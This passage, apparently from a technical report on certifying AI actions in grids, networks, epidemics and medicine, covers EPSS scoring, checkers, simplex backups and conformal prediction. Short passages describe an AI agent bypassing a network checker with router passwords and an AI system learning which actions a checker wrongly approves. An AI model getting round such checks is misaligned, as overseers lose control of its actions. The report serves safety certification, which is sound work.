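An automatic fallback then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, stop announcing their network addresses when they lose contact with the data centres. That is sensible if one site has a fault, but this time every site lost contact at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. The engineers had also lost their normal and backup remote access, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures slowed them down. Spain's automatic load shedding also worked as designed in 2025 and still raised the voltage. A certifier therefore has to examine what a fallback does when the whole system is failing.

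CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a validator had checked the update on the assumption that the software would supply 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never read it. The new update required a particular value there, so the software tried to read beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

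CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. In the risk estimate it fits better under P(not S), because the validator relied on a wrong description of the software receiving the update. A proof that the validator followed that description would not have prevented the crash.

In an earlier review, CrowdStrike (2024) attributed the decision to release the update partly to "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and to the success of the four previous updates of the same type. By the (n+1)/(n+2) rule, four successes in a row give the next update an expected success rate of only 83%, and none of the four had tested the field that failed.

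CrowdStrike has since added protections that do not depend on the validator. The software now checks the length of the list before reading from it, which would have prevented the crash whatever the validator had approved. The company also releases such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before anyone could stop the release.

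### Changes proposed by AI

Language models can now write network configurations. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) compares several systems that do this and notes that one of them, LLNet, has no built-in check before a configuration takes effect.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) shows that a network configuration can pass a syntax check and still be wrong. Only a third of the configurations that its AI agent wrote had valid syntax. A syntax checker returned the errors to the agent, which corrected 87.5% of them within five rounds. But with the syntax checker alone, none of the configurations was correct. Accuracy rose to 46% when the agent could also look up the network's current settings, and to 77% when it first described those settings in plain language. These percentages could have come from as few as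 13 test cases, so they are only rough estimates.

The checker in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) tests behaviour as well. It builds a copy of the network, applies the agent's configuration, and tries to send data between selected machines. If a test fails, the agent receives a report and revises the configuration until it passes. This can correct accidental mistakes, but each retry also gives a faulty configuration another chance to pass. If the checker misses 1% of faulty configurations and the agent submits ten different ones, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%, assuming the misses are independent. The reports could raise that chance by showing the agent which tests it must pass. Newer benchmarks such as *NetConfArena* (2026) also evaluate agents that revise configurations in response to feedback.

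The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a safer sequence, in which engineers check a change with a tool such as Batfish, introduce it in phases, and then monitor the network so they can reverse the change if necessary. It also describes VeriFlow, which sits between a network's central controller and its routers and blocks unsafe rules before they take effect. However, a checker can stop only the changes that pass through it. Brown and colleagues found that in most networks, engineers commonly make changes outside the official process. An AI agent with a router's password could do the same.

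## Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

A checker such as Batfish can prove that a firewall's rules block every outside packet to a database, but an attacker may still get in through a flaw in the firewall's own software. Researchers and software companies publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and defenders cannot fix them all promptly. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites data from hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws per month. Attackers use only a small share of all flaws, so knowing which ones would save defenders a great deal of work. But attackers gain when a defender's prediction is wrong, whereas people who react to epidemic forecasts are not trying to make them fail.

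### How EPSS scores a flaw

Most published flaws receive an identifier on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores every flaw on the list daily, estimating the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. A group at FIRST, an international association of security teams, has developed the system since 2020, and anyone can download the scores.

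The first version of the model had 16 inputs and fitted in a spreadsheet. The third, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, had 1,477. More than 1,000 of these identify the software's maker. Others record the type of flaw, its age, words in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The third version combines many decision trees, each of which sorts flaws by a series of simple questions about these inputs.

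The training data come from security companies' sensors, which include intrusion detectors on customers' networks and decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, these sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws. The model learned from these records which features tend to precede an attempt within 30 days.

Two measures describe a patching rule based on the scores. *Precision* is the share of the selected flaws that attackers try, and *recall* is the share of the tried flaws that the rule selects. (*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) calls recall "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a forecast's intervals.) For the third version, a rule of patching every flaw with a score of at least 36% had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%.

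Suppose a company has 10,000 open flaws and attackers will try 400 of them next month. With that precision and recall, the rule selects about 345 flaws, including 271 of the 400. A company that can fix 1,550 flaws a month can easily fix all those selected. The usual alternative is to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10, which can mean more than half of all published flaws, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that runs the EPSS model.

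EPSS is the better way to set priorities, but the rule leaves open 129 flaws that attackers will try to exploit. The small risks from low-scoring flaws also add up, as small chances of model error do over many actions, so a company that leaves thousands of these flaws open may well face attacks on some.

### Whether the probabilities are right

The fifth version of EPSS was due on 15 June 2026. On data from 4 May, it scored 0.633 at ranking flaws, against 0.514 for the fourth version. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.025. Jacobs and colleagues had reported 0.779 for the third version on a similar measure, but they used different data, so the fifth version's lower score is not evidence that the model has got worse.

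A good ranking is enough for setting priorities, but a certifier also needs calibrated probabilities. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* explains how to test calibration by grouping flaws by score and comparing each group's score with the share that attackers tried to exploit. If the scores are calibrated, attackers should try to exploit about 100 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 10%. Some attacks on low-scoring flaws are therefore expected, and a single one does not show that the model is wrong.

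Empirical Security says it refined the calibration in the fifth version, but its announcement gives no calibration figures. Outsiders can download the scores, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data or model, which makes a full independent check difficult.

Small probabilities can change a lot between versions of the model. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-3549* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.03% to 0.49% on the day the fifth version was due, probably because of the new model. A checker with a limit of one in 1,000 would have let a company leave that flaw unfixed on 14 June but not on 15 June, even if nothing about the flaw or its attackers had changed.

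### Attacks that the data miss

Most of the sensors detect attacks by matching known patterns, so they miss attacks for which they have no pattern. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* reports that the company tracks more than 18,000 flaws that attackers have exploited and that "even that understates reality". The sensors also count failed attempts, including those against computers that do not have the flaw.

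The number of exploited flaws therefore depends heavily on who is counting. The table compares figures from *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025), the security company VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), *Google* (Greig, 2026), which is a news report on Google's research, and *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025). CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

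| Who counts | What they count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS | Flaws with detected attempts, successful or not | About 12,000 a month |
| VulnCheck | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 495 in the first half of 2026 |
| Google | Flaws that people both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| CISA | Exploited flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure and have a remedy | 1,228 in total by December 2024 |

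A global score also gives little information about the risk to a particular organisation. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appear in attacks on more than one in 5,000 organisations. A bank that a hostile government has singled out faces a different risk from most organisations.

EPSS cannot score a flaw before someone publishes it. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 23% of newly exploited flaws showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. Delays in record-keeping add to the problem. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that had an identifier and a public description but no record on the CVE list.

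Published exploit code is an important input to EPSS, but *FORGE* (2026) points out that EPSS does not check whether the code works. This matters more now that AI can produce convincing fakes. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploit code has become common for prominent flaws. Empirical Security says the fifth version of EPSS classifies such code better.

Attackers can also read the scores. If most companies patch only flaws that score above 36%, a flaw scored at 20% may stay unpatched for longer and become more attractive to attackers. An attacker could also post fake exploit code for a harmless flaw to raise its score and waste defenders' time. These tricks matter to a certifier even if they are rare now, because the certifier cannot tell from past data how often attackers will use them once more decisions depend on the scores.

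Scores may also rise too late. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, examined 18% of the flaws on CISA's list over six months and concluded that EPSS was not an early warning. Netzer's employer sells vulnerability-management software. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it cannot show how many false alarms an earlier warning would have caused. The delay still matters to defenders who need time to test and install a patch.

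### NIST's estimate of past attacks

Mell and Spring proposed another measure in May 2025, in a paper for NIST, the US standards institute. It estimates the probability that sensors have already detected attacks on a flaw. NIST saw a need for it because EPSS deliberately leaves out past attacks. When EPSS's developers tried including them, the model relied on them so much that it gave low scores to almost every flaw without a recorded attack. As a result of leaving them out, EPSS underestimates the risk for flaws that attackers have used before. Lists of known exploited flaws can correct this, but nobody could measure how complete those lists were.

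The NIST measure combines a flaw's old EPSS scores. If s₁ to sₙ are its scores at the start of each 30-day period since publication, then

P(detected attack so far) ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ).

A score of 5% in each of 20 periods gives a combined probability of 64%. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16%, but its combined probability after 20 periods was 70%. Mell and Spring suggest that defenders use the highest of the current EPSS score, the NIST measure, and 100% if the flaw is on a list of known exploited flaws.

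The formula implied that, of 66,125 flaws published since March 2023, sensors had detected attacks on at least 1,006 by January 2025. Among flaws of all ages, several hundred had a probability of almost 100%, and many of these were missing from the lists that Mell and Spring checked. But even a threshold of 10% caught no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. Mell and Spring explain that attackers will inevitably use some low-probability flaws because there are so many of them.

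They also say that the measure's margin of error is unknown, because testing it requires attack data that are not public. Any error in the scores changes the result. If the true probability in each of the 20 periods were 2.5% instead of 5%, the result would be 40% instead of 64%. Provided the scores are not too high, the formula gives a lower limit on the probability of an attack. That is useful for finding gaps in a list, but a safety certificate needs an upper limit.

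### The surge of 2026

The number of published flaws grew far faster than usual in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

FIRST's original forecast range for 2026 was only just wide enough to include this surge, at least until mid-November. Computer Weekly reported that FIRST expected about 60,000 flaws, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000. In June the forecast rose to only about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. A defender who had hired staff for the central forecast would have had far too few.

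By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited 1,363 flaws by mid-November, or about 1.4% of the number published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports the same share for the first half of the year. But the share had been 2.7% in late 2023, and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 1.9% in early 2025. So it fell by about half before holding steady in 2026.

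In other counts, the share of published flaws known to be exploited falls further. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list rose 37% (Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That monthly rate rose by about two thirds, while monthly disclosures doubled between January and August.

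The share is also a poor measure of risk, because it divides the number of flaws attackers started using in a period by the number published in that period. Of VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws, 148 were more than a year old. Tracking only the flaws published in 2025 gives a different figure. CyberScoop reports that attackers had used 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1%, though that number can still grow.

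The number published also depends on record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, Jericho (2026) writes that the Linux kernel team knowingly gives identifiers to some bugs that are not security flaws.

Even if the share of published flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the danger can grow, because doubling the published flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 doubles the exploited ones from 700 to 1,400. Attackers also became faster. Garrity found that the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, as in the two previous years, which suggests that the extra flaws had not yet led to many more early attacks.

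Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI. Many of these flaws were new, and with only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%.

A stable share also does not show that EPSS stayed calibrated, because a model could predict the right total while scoring web software far too low and office software far too high. The comparison of the fourth and fifth versions used data from early May, before most of the year's flaws had appeared. A proper check would group the scores issued since June and compare them with later attacks, treating flaws found by people separately from those found by AI systems.

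### Training defenders in simulated networks

EPSS helps defenders decide which flaws to fix, but they also have to respond when an attacker gets in. Researchers train neural networks to do this by trial and error in simulated computer networks. The best-known simulations come from the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions run by defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

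The second challenge, in 2022, simulated 13 computers in three connected groups. In each turn, the defender could inspect a computer, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. It lost ten points each time the attacker disrupted the most important server and one point for each restoration. One scripted attacker had the network's layout and went directly to that server, while another explored the network group by group.

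The simulation left out much of a defender's real work. The attackers could not invent a new technique or change their script in response to the defender. Restoring a computer took one turn and lost the defender one point, regardless of how many people needed it at the time.

In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues tested their own defenders, one of which had come second in the competition, on changed networks and against an unfamiliar attacker. All of them did worse in both cases, even though the new attacker's strategy was less efficient than the ones they had trained against. A high score against known attackers therefore does not guarantee any limit on the damage a new one could do.

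Results are better when only the computing environment changes. An *emulated* network runs real operating systems and attack tools on virtual machines. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes CyGIL, a Canadian system that automatically builds a simulator from data collected on an emulated network. Agents trained in the simulator performed just as well on the emulated network. This shows that a simulator can capture how one particular network works. The study did not test the agents against human attackers, or on a working network where employees also behave unpredictably.

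### When an opponent chooses the case

Suppose a checker wrongly approves one in a million network configurations. If configurations arrive at random, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly approved. But an attacker who finds a wrongly approved configuration can submit it every time, which raises the chance to 100%. The 3/n rule therefore gives no protection against an attacker who searches for these errors, and an AI system that learns which actions the checker approves could become such an attacker.

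Let rᵢ be the risk in case i and qᵢ the frequency of that case. A past failure rate estimates the average risk, the sum of qᵢ × rᵢ. An attacker can change the frequencies after seeing the defence, so the only safe limit on the average risk is the largest rᵢ.

Defenders can sometimes use game theory to lower that limit by making the defence unpredictable. Suppose a security team can guard one of two servers each night. A successful attack costs €900,000 on the records server and €300,000 on the web server, and attacks on a guarded server fail. If 90% of past attacks hit the web server, guarding it every night would keep the average loss to €90,000 per attack, provided attackers didn't change their targets. But an attacker who notices that the web server is always guarded will switch to the records server, and the loss rises to €900,000 per attack.

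The team should instead guard the records server on a random 75% of nights and the web server on the rest. An attack on the records server then costs an average of €225,000 (25% of €900,000), and so does an attack on the web server (75% of €300,000), so the attacker gains nothing by switching. This limit on the average loss is two and a half times the estimate from past attacks, but it holds even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as each night's choice stays secret.

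Hammar and Stadler, in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), applied this idea to network defence. They let a simulated attacker and defender repeatedly adapt to each other, then tested the resulting defences on an emulated network. This method can deal with attackers who change their strategy within the simulation, but not with moves the simulation leaves out, such as attacks through a server the security team has forgotten or a flaw nobody has published.

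Worst-case methods don't require predicting which flaw an attacker will use. Proofs such as seL4's rule out whole classes of flaw. A network checker can calculate what an attacker who already controls one computer could reach, then repeat the calculation for every other computer, much as N-1 screening does for the components of a power grid. But one flaw can affect every computer that runs the same software, just as one short circuit in Texas made many solar plants cut their output. The checker should therefore treat all those computers as compromised at once, which requires an accurate list of the software on each one.

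## How small a risk each kind of model could support

Few assumptions behind a certificate are as easy to check as a list of installed software, which defenders can compare with the machines themselves. A certifier therefore usually has to infer from past trials how often a model is wrong. The four examples below do this for one invented action in each domain, assuming that the verifier works and that the specification names the right harms. The risk of harm is then at most b + P(not S), where b is the limit proved inside the model and P(not S) is the chance that the model is unsound for the action.

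### Four illustrative risk budgets

Suppose an AI system adjusts a power grid every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and a regulator accepts a 1% chance per year that the model is unsound for at least one of those actions. The chance per action, ε, can be at most about one in ten million. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is this low takes about 31.5 million actions without a failure, or 300 years on one grid. A system that acted once an hour would also need 300 years, because each action could be twelve times riskier but there would be only a twelfth as many to observe each year.

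Actions on one grid are not independent trials, but this hardly matters if errors come in short bursts, because the certifier can count years without a burst instead of actions. Errors that last for years are more serious. Observing a hundred grids for three years could provide 300 grid-years of data, but if all their models leave out the same process, three mild years might not reveal it.

Suppose an AI system decides once each winter whether schools can stay open during an epidemic, using a model of hospital admissions. If the model had been right in 20 comparable winters, the 95% upper limit on P(not S) would be about 14%. With b at 1%, the certifier could promise only that the risk is below 15%. One miss in those 20 winters would raise the limit on P(not S) to about 22%. The real record is shorter than 20 winters, since US officials have collected flu forecasts only since 2013. Counting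 50 states separately would give 1,000 trials and a limit of 0.3%, but those trials would not be independent, because forecasts for different states tend to fail in the same weeks. Winters are not fully independent either, because infections in one winter leave some people immune in the next.

A trial of an insulin controller measures harm directly, so it needs no separate estimate of P(not S). If 3,000 patient-years passed without a severe event, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.1% per patient-year. At that rate, 100,000 users would still have about 100 severe events a year. With 3,000 volunteers, the trial could be finished in one year, whereas a single grid would need 300 years without a severe event to support a limit of 1% per year.

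The number of people who take part matters. Suppose one person in 200 has an unusual sensitivity to insulin that the controller handles badly. A trial of 300 people for ten years has a 22% chance of including nobody with it, while a trial of 3,000 people for one year almost certainly includes some. All the volunteers also use the same software, so a later update could introduce a fault for everyone at once.

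Suppose an AI system asks to run an untrusted program on a computer that also holds secret data, and a proof like seL4's rules out access to that data through the kernel. The remaining risk is that one of the proof's assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the processor does not leak data through timing. This risk can't be measured as a failure rate. The timing flaws disclosed in 2018 had been in the processors' design all along, but people had run programs on them countless times without finding the flaws, because hardly anyone had looked. An assessor can only judge how likely such a flaw is. If the assessor puts the chance at 2%, running the program a million times does not raise it, but a flaw would affect every computer with that processor.

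### What correlated trials do to the numbers

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how much the independence assumption can matter. Let x be the chance that a system fails a test, and λ the chance that it fails again on the test straight after a failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is then

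(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ) × x / (1 − x)]^(n−1).

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. A system that fails one test in 1,000 then has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance rises to 74% and falls to 5% only after about 30,000 tests. If λ is 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so further tests add no information.

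Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that failures cluster in this way. As the system passes more tests, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises at first, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy, or that nobody is detecting the failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a system with a few failures can sometimes inspire more confidence than one with none.

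These are worst cases. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the independence assumption matters much less when the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults. A certifier can also check how well the testing finds errors, for example by putting known errors into a grid model and seeing whether the usual comparisons reveal them.

### A simple backup controller

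Since trials can rarely show that P(not S) is tiny, engineers also try to limit the harm when a model is wrong. The inequality assumes that an unsound model always leads to harm. If a safeguard prevents most of that harm, the limit becomes

P(H) ≤ b + h × P(not S),

where h is the highest plausible chance of harm when the model is unsound. Like P(not S), h needs its own evidence, which has to come from the conditions in which the model fails.

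One such safeguard is the *simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for it to work. If the voltage can rise by one volt a second and the backup needs three seconds to stop the rise, the monitor must switch while the voltage is at least three volts below the limit. If measurements also arrive ten seconds late, it must switch at least 13 volts below.

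Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the idea on a simulated local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. They call a state *recoverable* if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the neural network's next action. If the action could make the system unsafe, or leave it in an unrecoverable state, the backup takes over. Damare and colleagues prove that this switching keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state.

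In 100 runs with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched to the backup an average of about three steps before the voltage would have passed the limit. The architecture also kept the grid safe when Damare and colleagues attacked the neural network with inputs chosen to mislead it. But the proof relies on equations for the grid, which they compared with a detailed simulator and not with a real grid. The simulator's voltages differed by at most 0.21%. The certifier still needs a sound model, but it only has to cover the next few milliseconds and the system's behaviour under its backup.

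The AI system can act freely only where the backup can still recover, so a more cautious estimate of that region leaves the system less freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the region for mobile robots by recalculating it for current conditions and choosing among several backups. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because proofs made during design cannot cover everything a system will meet.

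The monitor and backup must not fail for the same reason as the AI system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a component can share its design faults. It also applies the architecture to perception as well as control. A backup can also cause harm, as automatic load shedding did in Spain. Switching a system off is not always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion.

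### Short approvals

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period. The system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone verified it again before the period ended. A short period makes the proof easier, but does not by itself lower the yearly risk, because the risks of successive approvals add up.

Renewal helps when new data improve the prediction, as they do for epidemic forecasts. However, the effects of an action can outlast its approval, as infections do after schools close again. Damare and colleagues therefore also require the system to be recoverable at the end of each approval.

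### Worst-case sets

In *robust optimisation*, a planner who does not trust the probabilities specifies a set of outcomes to guard against and chooses the plan that does best in the worst of them. A solver finds the worst outcome in the set for a proposed plan, adds it to the cases the plan must handle, and finds a new plan. It repeats these steps until no outcome in the set is worse than the planner has allowed for.

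*Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (Mahmutoğulları and Ergun, 2026) applies this to a model of the electricity market in eight countries around the North Sea. Demand, wind output and the converters on undersea cables can all deviate from the forecast, but a "budget" limits how many do so at once. Plans that ignored the uncertainty did very badly in the worst cases.

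Choosing the budget still requires a judgement about probability. If each of ten wind farms has an independent 1% chance of failing, a budget of two failures is too small in about one case in 9,000. But if one voltage disturbance disconnects all ten, as happened to many solar plants in Texas, a budget of two gives little protection.

The set also protects only against failures that the model can represent. In one market design that Mahmutoğulları and Ergun tested, offshore wind farms belonged to the price zone of the nearest coast. Under this design, an offshore converter failure was indistinguishable from normal operation, so the market provided no protection against one. Giving the wind farms their own zones made such failures distinguishable and cut total costs by up to 21%.

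*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to a choice between whole models. Suppose three epidemic models give a 1%, 2% and 30% chance that reopening schools overloads hospitals, and past data make these models 60%, 35% and 5% plausible. The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 2.8%. A cautious checker instead multiplies each model's plausibility by its predicted risk and uses the model with the largest product. The products are 0.6%, 0.7% and 1.5%, so the checker uses the 30% figure and refuses to approve the reopening. If more data cut the pessimistic model's plausibility to 1%, the checker would use the 2% figure instead.

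Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the figure chosen this way is at least as high as the true risk. The result does not establish how much data is enough, and it assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If all three epidemic models leave out the same factor, even the highest of their risk estimates could be too low.

### A sound limit that refuses every repair

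A worst-case set can be correct but useless. Suppose a town uses 350 megawatts (MW) and an AI system proposes switching off a power line for repairs. The other lines can safely bring in 300 MW, and a local wind farm can produce up to 200 MW. The forecast is for 150 MW of wind power, so the lines would carry the other 200 MW.

A checker that assumes the wind farm could produce anything from zero to its maximum calculates that the lines may have to carry between 150 and 350 MW. It refuses the repair because 350 MW is above the limit. The interval is sound, because the real flow will certainly fall inside it. But the interval ignores the weather, so the checker will refuse the repair every day that the town uses this much power. The line will then age without maintenance, which is also dangerous.

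*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes the same trade-off for restarting a grid after a blackout. A larger set protects against more conditions but makes plans overcautious, while plans based on a smaller one can fail when wind or solar output suddenly drops. To approve the repair, the checker needs evidence that the wind farm will produce at least 50 MW.

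### Intervals built from past errors

*Conformal prediction* can supply such evidence without a model of the weather. Suppose the operator ranks 99 earlier forecasts for the wind farm by how far output fell short, and the 95th smallest shortfall is 80 MW. If the new shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, there is at least a 95% chance that it will be at most 80 MW. In that case, the wind farm will produce at least 70 MW and the lines will carry at most 280 MW, so the checker can approve the repair with a risk of at most 5%.

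For a risk of one in 10,000, the same method needs at least 9,999 earlier forecasts, which would take 27 years to collect at one a day. It must also allow for the largest shortfall in those forecasts. If the wind farm once produced 130 MW less than forecast, the lines might have to carry 330 MW, and the checker would refuse again.

The method can work well in epidemiology. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) uses it to estimate how many people each infected person is currently infecting. On simulated flu data, coverage differed from the stated level by an average of 4 percentage points. The usual method was off by an average of 42 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 51% of the time. On real flu data, the new method's average gap was also 4 points, but the "true" value there was an estimate made at the end of the season.

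The guarantee depends on past and future errors being alike. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that mild links between successive errors do little damage, and that changing conditions are the real problem. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the damage from changing conditions during Covid-19. Models trained on business orders from before February 2020 predicted eight details, such as payment terms. Lee calibrated them on orders from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones. Each model gave a set of possible answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. The sets contained the right answer only 12% to 22% of the time for three of the details, and 73% to 99.9% of the time for the other five.

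Standard tests for changed conditions flagged all eight tasks, including the one with 99.9% coverage. A runtime monitor that relied on them would have stopped reliable models along with failing ones.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. With a target miss rate of 5%, one miss shifts the setting that controls their width as far as 19 successes shift it back, so over time about one prediction in 20 misses. In Lee's tests, this restored much of the lost coverage. But for a task with 459 possible answers, the prediction sets grew to contain between 74% and 89% of them. A checker that had to confirm that each action was safe under about 340 possibilities would approve very few.

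Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no method can avoid this problem entirely. If conditions can change without warning, they may change just after the method issues its interval, and the next outcome could then be any number. Only an interval that includes every possible number can guarantee each individual prediction.

Fang's own method therefore limits the average chance of a miss over time. An average of 5% over a year still permits 18 straight days of misses, and a grid can collapse in one day. Small limits also take a long time to become useful. Fang shows that before step 1/α, where α is the permitted average, the intervals must almost always include every number. With a limit of one in ten million, a checker for the grid that acts every five minutes could approve nothing for about 95 years.

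### Physical limits on what the AI can change

Engineers can also restrict an AI system's equipment so that even its worst action does little damage. An insulin pump that holds only five units cannot deliver 300, even if it jams or its controller miscalculates, but the patient would have to refill it often. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that fenced-off operating areas, remote off-switches and verified sensors may be feasible even if more ambitious guarantees are not.

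Isolating a program, as seL4 does, restricts it in a similar way. In the inequality, such limits lower h and leave P(not S) unchanged.

However, small permitted actions can add up. If 1,000 AI-controlled batteries are each allowed to change their output by 1 MW, and all respond to the same price signal, they can shift 1,000 MW, nearly as much as the grid lost near Odessa in 2021. The limit must therefore apply to their combined change in output. A tight limit also makes the AI system less useful in an emergency, because a system that can change output by only 10 MW cannot replace a large power station.

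### Harm that appears late or cannot be undone

A monitor protects people only if it detects a problem while the backup can still correct it. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year with gene therapies designed by an AI system, and any harm appears five years after treatment. By the time the first patients fall ill, the clinic will have treated 5,000 people. Adaptive conformal prediction would not help either, because it can correct its intervals only after the outcomes are known.

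The clinic could treat a small group first and wait. But if ten patients remain healthy for five years, the 95% upper limit on the risk is still 26%. To support a limit of 1%, the clinic would have to follow about 300 patients for five years before treating anyone else.

If nobody can reverse the harm, even an immediate warning comes too late. In Damare and colleagues' terms, a harmful gene therapy leaves the patient in an unrecoverable state, so the certificate depends entirely on the prediction made beforehand. Harm can be irreversible even when the action that caused it is not. For example, a network operator can correct a firewall rule within minutes but cannot retrieve data that someone has already copied.

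The table compares the domains on these points. "Opponent" means someone who gains by making the model's prediction wrong.

| Domain | Repeat trials | Speed of feedback | Can people undo the harm? | Effect of human behaviour | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power flows on a grid | Many, but they share weather and equipment | Seconds to minutes | Often, by reversing the order | Small, unless many customers act together | Only in a deliberate attack |
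| Grid oscillations and cascades | Few severe ones | Seconds, often too fast for operators | Not once the grid collapses | Owners' settings and operators' decisions matter | Only in a deliberate attack |
| Epidemic policy | About one season a year | Weeks | No | Large, and it changes with the forecast | No |
| Insulin dosing | Several meals a day for each patient | Minutes to hours | Usually, if someone treats low glucose in time | Meals and exercise matter | Rarely |
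| Gene changes in patients | Few in people, many in laboratory cells | Can take years | Often not | Small | No |
| Verified software | Unlimited runs, but on the same hardware designs | Immediate for a crash, possibly years for a leak | A crash, often. A leak, no | Small inside the proof, larger in its specification | Yes |
| Network configuration | About 100 checked changes a week at Alibaba | Minutes | A wrong route, yes. A leak, no | Engineers make changes outside the official process | Yes, for security rules |
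| Attacks on software flaws | Thousands of flaws a month | Days to months, and sensors miss some attacks | Stolen data, no | Attackers react to the defence | Always |
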